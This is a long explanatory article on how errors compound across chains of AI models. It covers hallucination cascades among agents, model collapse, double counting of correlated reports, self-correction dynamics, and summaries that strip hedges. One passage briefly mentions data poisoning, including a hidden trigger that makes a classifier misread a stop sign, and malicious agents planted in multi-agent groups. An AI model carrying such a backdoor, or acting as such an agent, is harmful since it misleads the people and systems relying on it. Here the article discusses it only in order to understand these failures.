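# How errors compound when one AI model's guess becomes another model's evidence

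## What does it mean for one model's guess to become another model's evidence?

An AI system often consists of several models working in sequence, each using the previous one's output. That output may be a prediction, a generated image or a summary, and it may be wrong. When the next model treats it as an observation, the final result rests on a guess but appears to rest on a fact. Engineers have long called this error propagation. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the problem in systems built on large language models (LLMs), the text-producing models behind chatbots. It uses the term "cascading failure" for early errors that grow as a run goes on.

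*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) gives an example in which four AI agents, each a language model with its own instructions, write a financial report together. The Researcher extracts figures from Boeing's official filings and gives the company's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true value is $63.1 billion. The Analyst uses the wrong figure to compute a year-on-year increase of 8.3%. The Writer describes the increase as "significant cost headwinds" and attributes it to supply chain disruptions. The Reviewer has no access to the filings, so it can only check whether the report is internally consistent. Because it is, the Reviewer approves it as "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning".

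The Analyst's arithmetic may be correct. The Writer added a cause that no cost figure could establish, but it had no reason to doubt the figure itself. The mistake became harder to find as it passed from one model to the next. A reader can catch the $71.2 billion by checking the filing. Catching the wrong growth rate requires the figures for two years and a division, and the sentence about supply problems can't be checked against any line in the accounts. Common sense doesn't help much either, because the invented figure is about 13% too high, which Singh and Pawar consider well within the plausible range for a company like Boeing.

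### The basic terms

The Researcher is the *upstream model*, which produces an output, and the Analyst is the *downstream model*, which takes that output as input. These positions are relative, since the Analyst is also upstream of the Writer. A *handoff* is the point where one system's output becomes another's input, so four agents in a row have three handoffs.

An *observation* is information recorded from the thing itself, such as a photograph, a laboratory value or a quoted passage. An *inference* is a conclusion that a person or a model draws from observations, and it may be wrong even if the observations are right. The cost printed in Boeing's filing is an observation, while the growth rate and the claim of supply problems are inferences. The $71.2 billion figure is harder to classify because it looks like a quotation from the filing but isn't one. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026),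 which describes a design for AI agents with lasting memory, sorts stored claims into observations, hypotheses and "attributed reports", meaning things that some source said. The Analyst has an attributed report that costs were $71.2 billion, with the Researcher as the source, but uses the figure in its calculations as if it were an observation.

A *point estimate* is the single most likely answer, passed on without the alternatives or their probabilities. Suppose a model gives one figure a 60% chance of being right and another figure 40%. If it outputs only the first, the next model receives no information about the second. Xia and colleagues point out that richer formats, such as a range of probabilities, keep distinctions that a point estimate loses.

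Confidence is *calibrated* when it matches how often the answer is right, so that about 80% of the claims given 80% confidence are true. Even a perfectly calibrated 60% does not help the Analyst if the Researcher does not pass it on. Xia and colleagues therefore distinguish propagation, which is what happens to a confidence score as it moves between components, from producing the score, calibrating it and communicating it to a person. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show with a counterexample that confidence can be calibrated at each step but not for the run as a whole. Each step builds on the agent's own earlier outputs, so errors tend to occur together.

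*Hallucination* here means content a model produces that its input or sources do not support. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), the word first referred to machine translations unrelated to the original text. Summarisation researchers then applied it to anything the source document did not support, true or not, and many people now use it for any fluent falsehood. The paper gives an example of how these definitions conflict. A passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where Holmes lives answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on general question answering might not.

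Liu and colleagues prefer a broader definition, under which a model hallucinates when it makes a claim that is false in whatever reference world the task uses. The older definition, based on whether the source supports the claim, is more practical for handoffs because anyone with both texts can compare an output with its input without first establishing what is true. By that test, the $71.2 billion figure contradicts its source. The supply chain explanation cannot be confirmed from the source, though it could be correct.

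*Provenance* is the record of where a piece of information came from and what was done to it. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) attach such a record to every claim passed along a chain of five agents. The record holds the claim's support status, source, evidence and transmission history. A claim can be false even when its record is accurate, and Cao and Dou's measure of preserved provenance tests only whether an agent kept the record it received. A citation gives even less assurance than such a record. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of evidence tracing in AI agents, warns that current systems often fail to distinguish between having a citation, citing a relevant source and citing a source that supports the claim.

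### When the problem arises

A wrong upstream output leads to a case like Boeing's only if the output is uncertain, that uncertainty is lost or goes unused at the handoff, and the downstream system cannot go back to the original source.

When the upstream system is a language model, its output is nearly always uncertain, and the text seldom shows how uncertain. A guessed cost figure looks the same as a correctly copied one. Xia and colleagues note that LLMs write fluently even when a question is underspecified or lies outside what the model effectively knows.

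A system's design can strip the uncertainty from a guess. In the arrangement that Singh and Pawar describe, each agent receives only its predecessor's text, with no confidence scores, provenance or source documents. Rewording can also remove the uncertainty. Liu and colleagues insist that anyone who splits a text into separate claims for checking must keep "X is true" apart from "X is likely true", and a summary that drops the word "likely" turns the second claim into the first.

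Even when one model passes its uncertainty to the next, that uncertainty may still have no effect. Xia and colleagues describe an office assistant that answers questions about company policy. A staff member asks about an exception for a contractor's laptop, and the search finds rules about employees but very little about contractors. The system records that its coverage is thin. It can then search again, hold the answer for a human reviewer or attach a warning. If it does none of these, the note about thin coverage stays in a log and the staff member receives an answer that looks as reliable as any other.

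Once a claim has lost its record of uncertainty, only access to the source can show whether it is wrong. Boeing's Reviewer agent needed the filing, not a confidence score, to catch the error. Without the source, later oversight has little to check the claim against. Xia and colleagues make the same point about confidence signals, which no later audit or governance process can restore once they disappear between two components.

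Three settings differ mainly in how easy it is to get back to the source behind a model's guess. In chains of AI agents, one model's text becomes the next model's input, often with no person reading in between, but the source document usually exists and a designer could attach it. In medicine, an AI-written note or a scan that a model partly filled in can become the basis for a later diagnosis, but a doctor can often ask the patient or repeat the scan. In police work, investigators have run face recognition searches on faces that software had completed, sharpened or predicted from DNA, as if they were photographs of a suspect. With a face predicted from DNA, there may be no photograph of the person to consult.

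### Three problems with different causes

Most methods for catching a model's mistakes look at one output at a time. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) argues that this is too narrow once one agent's output becomes another agent's context. A person who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may doubt it, but a downstream model receives that answer as a premise to work from. The paper models recovery and attenuation as well as amplification. A later agent may well drop or correct a false claim, though how often each outcome occurs has to be measured.

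Training new models on the output of old ones is a separate problem, known as model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, define it as a degenerative process in which generated data pollute the training set of the next generation of models. Rare cases disappear first because a sample can miss them. In ten rolls of a fair die, for example, the chance of never seeing a 2 is (5/6)^10, or about 16%. A new die built to match ten rolls without a 2 would never land on 2, and neither would any later die in the series. When Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on text from its predecessor, performance fell, but only slightly if they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round.

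Model collapse changes the models themselves over generations, while the Boeing error needs no training and can happen in an afternoon. A comparison with the filing would have stopped the error, but mixing original data into a training set would not have.

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) had models answer questions from web pages, turned some of the answers into articles, and put those articles among the pages for the next round. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Druck and Smith did not retrain the models, yet in 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. When asked for the best streamers on the video site Twitch, a model at first gave ten different lists in ten attempts. In each round, one article written by the model replaced an original page, and after five rounds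 all ten lists named exactly the same people. One streamer who had appeared in half of the original lists was now in all of them, and another who had been a frequent choice was in none.

This study counts as a handoff because the model was given its own earlier text as a reference. The study is limited as evidence about the real web because Druck and Smith, who work at a marketing firm, did not simulate the new human writing that would normally appear alongside the generated articles. They also measured variety rather than accuracy, and identical answers can still be correct.

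Deliberate planting of false content differs again, because it has an author with a purpose. In data poisoning, an attacker slips crafted examples into a model's training data. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, mention a hidden trigger that makes an image classifier take a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Other attacks put a malicious agent into a group of agents. The Boeing case has no adversary, and every agent after the first may follow its instructions to the letter. (Researchers who study such chains do insert false figures on purpose, as Singh and Pawar did, but these stand in for accidents.)

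The difference matters for defence because much of security consists of establishing who sent a message. *Stored Is Not Supported* treats that as a separate question from whether any evidence supports the message. A cryptographic signature on the Researcher's output would have proved only that the $71.2 billion figure came from the Researcher. Singh and Pawar argue that accidental errors are more widespread than attacks because they require no ill intent. That seems likely, but they give no count to support it.

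### Earlier forms of the problem

Language-processing software had this weakness well before LLMs. A typical older system was a chain of separate programs. One split a text into words, another labelled each word as a noun, a verb and so on, another worked out the grammar of each sentence, and the last extracted names or relations. Each program usually passed on only its best answer. In the sentence "I saw her duck", for example, if the labelling program labels "duck" a noun, the grammar program receives only that label, with no sign that a verb was nearly as likely. Some builders passed on a ranked list of candidates instead, which took more computing time.

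The same pattern can occur without a model when people copy medical notes. *Sloppy and Paste* (Hirschtick, 2012), a commentary for a US government patient-safety site, traces such copying back at least a hundred years and describes a case involving one copied abbreviation. A 78-year-old man came to an emergency department with chest pain. His record listed "PE" under past medical history, which the doctor read as pulmonary embolus, a blockage in a lung artery, usually from a blood clot. The doctor ordered a CT scan to look for one. The patient said he had never had a pulmonary embolus. Searching back through the record, the doctor found that "PE" had first appeared nearly ten years earlier, where it clearly meant "physical examination". Somebody had probably pasted it under the wrong heading, and later notes repeated it.

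The patient came to no harm, and the doctor added a correction. Hirschtick was not sure the correction would last, because by then the embolus had been "confirmed" numerous times in the record and refuted once. All of those confirmations were copies of a single slip. *Double counting* means treating several outputs that come from one source as independent support, and it explains how an error can look better established the longer it survives. A conversation with the patient, the original source, stopped this one.

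In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) examined more than 104 million clinical notes and found that 50.1% of the words duplicated earlier documentation. About half of the duplicated text came from the same author's earlier notes, and the rest came from other authors' notes. Much of this duplication is harmless, since a patient's history does not change from day to day.

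Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, looked for the harmful part of copying in one hospital's intensive care unit. Between 2017 and 2022, copied text rose from 42% to 56% of what resident doctors wrote in their daily notes. A reviewer compared the copied passages in 173 notes with laboratory results, drug records and similar sources, and found at least one error in 86% of the notes. That figure needs some care because it relies on one reviewer and 61% of the errors were omissions, such as a plan that did not mention a drug the patient was receiving. Only 11% were outdated statements, the kind of error one would most expect from copying, and only these became more frequent as the share of copied text rose.

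Grattan and colleagues report a growing concern that errors of this sort will feed into AI documentation tools. Such tools may also reduce copying. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study of note-drafting software in a network of emergency departments, found less copied-forward text in the AI-assisted notes but did not check the notes' accuracy.

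## How does a probability turn into a fact at a handoff?

Hirschtick's patient, whose record listed "PE", makes a convenient example. Suppose that a model had read the abbreviation instead of a doctor, and that a second model used the result. The upstream model gives a probability of 0.8 that the man once had a pulmonary embolus. The downstream model has to estimate whether he has ever taken blood thinners. Among patients with a past embolus the chance is 0.9, and among patients without one it is 0.2. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

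The correct answer averages over both readings of the abbreviation. With probability 0.8 the embolus was real and the chance is 0.9. With probability 0.2 there was no embolus and the chance is 0.2. Together that makes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. In general, let x be what the upstream model saw, z the thing it tried to work out, and y the downstream answer. Then

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(y|z) p(z|x)

where the bar means "given" and the sum runs over every possible value of z. A system that hands over a point estimate computes p(y|best z) instead, which here is 0.9. The downstream model has made no mistake, because 0.9 is correct for a patient who certainly had an embolus. It just isn't correct for this patient, whose embolus is only probable.

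The overstatement equals the upstream model's doubt multiplied by how much the downstream answer depends on the guess: (1 − 0.8) × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.14. The handoff therefore adds no error if the upstream model is rightly certain, or if the downstream answer would be the same whether or not the guess is true. A handoff can also understate a probability. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 that a scan is clear, and that 1% of patients with clear scans need treatment, compared with 90% of other patients. The patient's overall probability of needing treatment is about 19%, but a system that receives only the word "clear" will report 1%.

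A third model now estimates whether anyone has warned the man not to take ibuprofen, which is risky to combine with blood thinners. The chance is again 0.9 if he has taken blood thinners and 0.2 if he hasn't, so the correct figure is 0.76 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.732. But the third model receives "has taken blood thinners" as a fact, so it also outputs 0.9. With more steps of the same kind, the correct figure falls towards 0.67 while the output stays at 0.9. More than half of the eventual gap between the two figures appears at the first handoff.

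This arithmetic assumes that the upstream 0.8 is calibrated and that y depends on x only through z. Real records often violate the second assumption. If the man's drug list includes warfarin, a blood thinner, that bears directly on the second question, whatever "PE" meant. A downstream model that receives only the diagnosis doesn't get the drug list, so the handoff loses evidence as well as the uncertainty about the diagnosis.

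*UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of average for an AI agent that makes a series of decisions. It splits the uncertainty at each step into an intrinsic part, which would remain even if every earlier decision were settled, and an extrinsic part, which the step inherits. In the blood thinner example, the variance of the yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), or 0.182 at p = 0.76. The intrinsic part is 0.104, and the extrinsic part, which comes from doubt about the embolus, is 0.078, about 43% of the total. According to *UProp*, methods designed for single answers typically estimate only the intrinsic part.

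One reason systems don't average over every possible history is the amount of computation it takes. An agent with ten options at each of five steps has 100,000 possible histories, and the number grows exponentially with the number of steps. Duan and colleagues instead estimate the inherited uncertainty from a sample of complete runs. Other methods can also carry a distribution forward, but all of them need more from the upstream model than its single best answer.

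### Counting one source twice

Double counting can also remove doubt, as it did when copies of the "PE" entry seemed to confirm one another. A report's strength is its likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio of each independent report. If the prior odds are even, two independent reports with a ratio of 4 each raise them to 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94.

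If both reports summarise the same document and add nothing of their own, the second would have agreed with the first whether or not the claim was true. Its likelihood ratio, given the first report, is 1, so the correct odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. A system that treats the reports as independent and multiplies their ratios gives a 6% chance of error when the real chance is 20%.

A model that receives two agreeing reports may be unable to tell whether they are independent or one copies the other. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) gives an example in which each report comes from a source that is right 70% of the time. The claim should get a probability of 0.70 if one report copies the other, and about 0.845 if they are independent. A rule that uses only the reports must give the same probability in both cases, so it will be wrong by at least 0.07 in one of them. Choosing the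 right probability requires information about where the reports came from.

Most real cases lie somewhere between copying and independence. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, worked out the exact answer for a simple version, in which one source produces three reports and each report is right 65% of the time. When all three agree, their combined weight depends on how strongly their errors go together:

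| Correlation between reports | Worth how many independent reports | Probability, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

Counting every source once is therefore correct only in the case in the last row. Shao and colleagues told language models to do this even when the reports' errors were independent. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, and their answers moved further from the correct probability because they had discarded real evidence.

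Bara tested the opposite mistake, treating repeated estimates as independent, with a small language model and 300 fictional companies. The model estimated each company's quarterly revenue from a memo that gave the figure only indirectly and with some error. Bara then pooled the estimates on that assumption and computed a 95% interval. With one estimate, the interval contained the true revenue 94% of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, it did so only 26% of the time. With 16 estimates from 16 different memos, it did so 93% of the time, so the number of estimates did not by itself cause the drop.

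Part of the problem was that the model tended to misread a memo the same way each time. If n reports have normally distributed errors with correlation ρ, they carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent reports. Bara's fitted values imply a correlation of about 0.81, so the 32 estimates were equivalent to roughly 1.2 independent ones.

Discarding reports that read alike seems to be a poor way to remove shared sources. When Bara tested a standard measure of text similarity, changing only the wording of the explanations changed the apparent number of sources by 1.4 on average, while quadrupling the actual number changed it by 0.04. This was one method on one artificial task, but similarity alone probably can't identify shared sources, because honest witnesses often use the same words. Voting doesn't help either when the voters share their evidence. In *Language-model agents'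 beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read a common feed still accepted a rumour more than half the time under majority voting. The same happened under a judge model, even though the judge could see the original material.

### Why processing cannot add evidence

The *data processing inequality* sets a general limit on what a downstream model can recover. It uses mutual information, written I(A;B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, and is zero if the two are unrelated. Suppose that a scene S produces a photograph X, and that a program makes a new image Y from X alone. Then

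I(S;Y) ≤ I(S;X)

In words, nothing the program does to the photograph can increase the information it carries about the scene. The two sides are equal only if the processing loses none of that information. Replacing a probability with a best guess usually loses some, since 0.8 and 0.99 both become "yes" and no later step can recover the difference.

Suppose the last character on a blurred number plate could equally well be a 3 or an 8. A sharpening model has to draw something, and if 8s were more common in its training images, it may draw a crisp 8. The strokes that distinguish this 8 from a 3 came from the training, because the photograph contained no evidence either way. The 8 might be right, but a plate-reading program that is 99% accurate on sharp images will now report it with great confidence. That confidence reflects how clearly the 8 was drawn, and is little evidence of which character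 is on the actual plate.

Sharpening may still help a person or program that reads blurred images badly, because processing can make existing information easier to use. The inequality rules out an improvement only for an ideal reasoner, who could always do at least as well with the original image. No actual reader is ideal, so a measured gain in accuracy is consistent with the inequality.

A model's training may also contain real information about the case. Bara points out that a model told only to paraphrase a report may correct it using what it learned in training. Likewise, a sharpening model trained on clear photographs of this same car might restore the right character. The limit then applies to the photograph and the training together, and the extra detail still comes from the training rather than the photograph. To guard against this, Bara used fictional companies and checked that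 the model couldn't estimate their revenue from their names.

### Do errors multiply?

According to a popular argument, long chains of AI steps are bound to fail because errors multiply. If each step succeeds with probability p and all n steps must succeed, the chain succeeds with probability p^n. Ten steps at 0.95 give about 0.60. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces a well-known version of the argument to a 2023 post by the AI researcher Yann LeCun about tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. With a 1% chance of error per token, a text of 100 tokens would be entirely correct only 37% of the time.

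The formula holds only if no later step repairs an earlier error. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explicitly assumes this for tokens. The assumption is too strict for many texts, since a writer can correct a slip in the next sentence.

Lin and colleagues show that a chain's exact chance of success is the product of each step's chance of success *given that all the earlier steps succeeded*. People usually multiply overall success rates instead, which works for independent steps but can otherwise be very inaccurate. Suppose two steps both succeed if a coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. Each has a success rate of 1/2, so the product is 1/4, but the chain succeeds half the time. If one step needs heads and the other tails, the product is still 1/4, but the chain never succeeds. When Lin and colleagues measured agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household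 that agents navigate by text, successes tended to occur together. Beyond the first few steps, multiplying overall rates underestimated the chance of success for both models tested.

Arbuzov and colleagues also object that tokens aren't equally risky. They cite a finding that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend much on distant context, and they expect errors to concentrate in those tokens. If 9 tokens in 100 carried a 1% risk and the rest carried none, the text would be correct 91% of the time, compared with 37% if all 100 carried that risk. The 91% figure is probably too high, because the difficult tokens should have a higher error rate than the average. Arbuzov and colleagues also acknowledge that the rates in their model haven't yet been measured together on a single benchmark.

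The formula p^n does better on tasks where every step depends on the one before. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models on tasks such as tracking account balances or following a hidden chain of links. A curve of this type fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, and agents rarely recovered from a mistake. The formula assumes a constant p, but accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with chains of 8 links. The formula predicts about 76% for 16 links, but the model managed 13%. The tasks were artificial and most of the models are old or small by the standards of late 2026, so the shape of the decline matters more here than its speed.

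The philosopher Toby Ord concluded in 2026 that an AI agent's risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on. Results on realistic work had first seemed to favour a constant p. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggested that an agent might face the same risk in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, and the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time would be about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, had found that the 80% lengths were four to six times shorter than the 50% lengths, a larger gap than a constant risk allows.

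*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives another explanation, which is that a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure at every step and the other half carry 20%. The average risk at the first step is 10.5%. By the eleventh step, most of the hard tasks have already failed, so the average risk among the tasks still running is only 3%, although the risk within each task never changed. Success rates by task length cannot distinguish this effect from a real decline in risk within each task.

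Zhao also tested whether the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. In four experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps both versions shared. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists the models had to read. Someone who measures p on short tasks and raises it to a high power may therefore be using a value of p that is too high.

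### When later steps repair errors

The forecast is very different if the model also allows errors to be repaired. Suppose that at each step a correct state becomes wrong with probability 0.05, and a wrong state is repaired with probability 0.2. If e is the current error rate, the next one is 0.8e + 0.05(1 − e). The rate levels off at 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.2) = 20%, where as many states become wrong as are repaired.

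| Steps | No repair | Repair, starting at 0% wrong | Repair, starting at 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 43% |
| 5 | 23% | 15% | 27% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% | 22% |
| 20 | 64% | 20% | 20% |
| 50 | 92% | 20% | 20% |

The first column of results is 1 − 0.95^n, which approaches 100% as n grows. With repair, the starting point eventually stops mattering, and a chain that begins with many errors ends with fewer. The blood-thinner example follows the same equation, with 0.1 in place of 0.05, which is why its probability settled near 0.67. The "repair" in that example was only luck, though, since a man with no embolus might have taken blood thinners for some other reason.

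Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this equation in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* for a model that repeatedly revises its own answer. They estimated the two rates from a single round of revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, for eight models and eight sets of questions. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy. When they artificially changed the initial accuracy, the final accuracy did not change. In these tests the model received the original question again in every round, so it could always check its answer against the question.

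How often a model corrects its wrong answers or abandons its right ones after reading another model's work depends heavily on which model is reading which. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) gave two small open models the same 500 arithmetic problems. After reading Mistral's worked solutions, Llama 3.2 fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. After reading Llama's solutions, Mistral fixed 263 of its 327 wrong answers and changed only 10 of its 173 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%.

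The levelling-off point explains both results. Llama's error rate levels off at about 41% and started at 16%, so the extra input pushed it up. Mistral's levels off at about 7% and started at 65%, so it fell. An extra step helps only if the current error rate is above the levelling-off point, which makes good systems hard to improve this way. Reitich calculates that at 95% accuracy, the repair rate has to be 19 times the rate of new damage to break even. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) makes the same point about reasoning models that already answer most questions correctly. Reitich gives an older example in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 maths problems and went from 191 right to 183.

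These rates can change with the material a model receives. Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own working programs and broke 28 of them, but it broke 100 when it also received material from Mistral for the same tasks. Reitich also tested whether one can measure two successive steps separately and combine the results. The combined figures were usually within a few percentage points of the direct measurement on the same problems, but were off by as much as 13 points for some groups of problems.

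Whether p^n or the repair model fits a pipeline depends mostly on what information is available to the later steps. For the cost figure, the agents that wrote the Boeing report are close to the p^n case, because no agent after the first had the filing. An agent that runs tests on the code it writes, or returns to the original question each time, has a real chance of repairing errors. Many pipelines are a mixture. A reviewer without the filing could still have caught a mistake in the Analyst's division, so the same chain may correct its arithmetic but keep a wrong input. A single repair rate would hide that difference. Neither formula suits a group of agents that all read one faulty document and then vote, because their errors have a common cause that adding more agents of the same kind does not remove.

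## Why does the receiving system believe what it is given?

A downstream model that can't consult the source can judge its input only by the wording. Language models often remove the words that express doubt, even when a user asks only for a paraphrase.

### How rewriting removes doubt

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether five language models keep the degree of certainty that a text expresses, for example through hedges such as "may", "suggests" and "possibly". The models paraphrased 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. They also rewrote the findings as news and the radiology sentences for patients. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judged whether the original or the new version sounded more certain.

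One radiology report described extra empty space behind the breastbone and gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, as one possible cause. When the open model Qwen3 paraphrased the report, it stated that the disease was the cause. A doctor who read only the paraphrase might start treating the patient for the disease.

The table gives the share of outputs that sounded either more or less certain than the original.

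| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude 4.5 (H) | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 (fl) | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The problem was worst in news rewriting, partly because the Claude and Gemini models switched to stronger verbs such as "discovered". Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which human writers also stated about 30% of scientific findings more strongly when reporting them in the media.

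The exact percentages are uncertain. When 129 people compared 240 of the same pairs of texts, they agreed only weakly about which version sounded more certain. GPT-5.4-mini came closer to the average human judgement than a typical individual did, so it seems a reasonable judge, even though how certain a text sounds is rather vague. Belem and colleagues also chose half of the radiology sentences because they contained an expression of uncertainty, so the rates in ordinary reports may be lower.

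A summary can also keep a claim's hedge but drop its limits. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for results restated as claims about a whole category of people or things, past results restated in the present tense, and findings turned into recommendations. In one case, the original reported that a weekly dose of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by Llama 3.3 omitted the dose and the 26-week period, and called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for such patients, although the original finding did not mention safety.

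A broad conclusion of this kind appeared in 20 of 100 medical abstracts, 89 of Llama 3.3's summaries of them and 65 of ChatGPT-4o's, but only 19 of Claude 2's. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared some of the models with experts who had summarised the same articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. Broad conclusions were about as common in the experts' summaries as in the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

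This test is strict because it counts a change from "was associated with" to "is associated with" as a broadening, which many readers wouldn't call an error. Peters and Chin-Yee also note that the broader claims often still contained a "may" or a "suggests", so their results are better evidence that models drop the limits on a finding than that they drop the doubt about it. The work by Belem and colleagues is more direct evidence on doubt.

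Changing the prompt has given mixed results. When Peters and Chin-Yee told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion roughly doubled. DeepSeek's broad summaries rose from 46 to 87 out of 100, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Belem and colleagues had more success with their changes, which reduced shifts in certainty but did not eliminate them.

The two studies also found opposite effects of temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend 0 for important work. Belem and colleagues found that always picking the most likely next word, which is essentially temperature 0, made shifts in certainty more common. Both may be right, since one measured the breadth of a claim and the other its certainty.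 A user who sets the temperature to 0 might then get narrower claims with fewer hedges. Choosing a model presents a similar problem, since the Claude models were the exception in the 2025 study, but the Claude model in the 2026 study changed the certainty of three quarters of its news rewrites.

Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that models drift towards confidence because of the stage of training in which people rate their answers. If raters prefer a confident and widely applicable answer to a precise but complicated one, the model learns to produce more of the first kind. Their experiment didn't test this hypothesis.

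A summary may drop the hedges people use in speech. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that when a model shortened transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos on medical topics, conversational hedges tended to disappear. Formal hedges increased in some setups, but by a smaller amount. A speaker's hesitation can be a sign that a medical claim is shaky, but a system that checks the shortened transcript for misinformation can't use that sign if it has been cut.

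Published research may be changing in the same direction. *SciZoom* (2026) compared machine learning abstracts from before and after the spread of LLMs and found that hedges fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" stayed level. AI-assisted writing would produce this pattern, but so might a change in what reviewers and conferences reward, and the figures aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

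### Why guesses and observations look alike to a model

A hospital database can keep laboratory results in one field and suspected diagnoses in another, and a program can treat the two fields differently. A language model, by contrast, receives its input as a single sequence of tokens. Chat systems insert markers between the user's message and the model's reply, but within a passage of text, no such marker separates a measured value from a guess. The model has to tell them apart by their phrasing, which rewriting tends to alter.

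*Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) tested whether a model trusts an encyclopedia over a passage that another model made up, using general-knowledge questions from two standard collections. For each question, the researchers prepared a Wikipedia passage and a model-written passage of similar length. They kept only the questions where the two passages, used separately, led to different answers and exactly one answer was right. Then they gave the model both passages in random order.

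GPT-4 answered correctly 91% of the time on one collection and 95% on the other when only the generated passage was right, compared with 18% and 19% when only the Wikipedia passage was right. GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models also did far better when the generated passage was correct. The models also favoured passages generated by other models, though usually less strongly than their own.

The models preferred generated passages to retrieved ones partly because the generated passages more closely resembled the question. A passage written to answer a question naturally echoes its wording, and the preference grew stronger as the difference in resemblance increased. Completeness also mattered. The search system had cut Wikipedia articles into pieces of about 100 words, which can begin or end in the middle of an explanation, whereas the generated passages were whole. The researchers had first suspected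 that each model was choosing whatever agreed with its training, but this mattered less than resemblance and was not the main reason, because the preference persisted when the generated passage contradicted what the model had learned.

The preference for generated passages was right more often than wrong. A system that always chose the generated passage would have been right in 1,120 of GPT-4's 1,883 conflicts in the first collection (59%) and 1,712 of 2,393 in the second (72%). GPT-4's own results work out at about 61% and 73%, so seeing both passages gave it almost no ability to tell which one to believe.

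These models are several generations old, and newer ones may handle such conflicts much better. But the causes could persist, because search systems still cut documents into pieces and generated answers still echo the question.

Labelling a passage as model-written might help, though the 2024 results don't show whether it would. The label is more text for the downstream model to read, so it can change the answer only if that model has learned to give labelled passages less weight. A system could also use the label outside the model, for example to remove generated passages before the model reads anything, which doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

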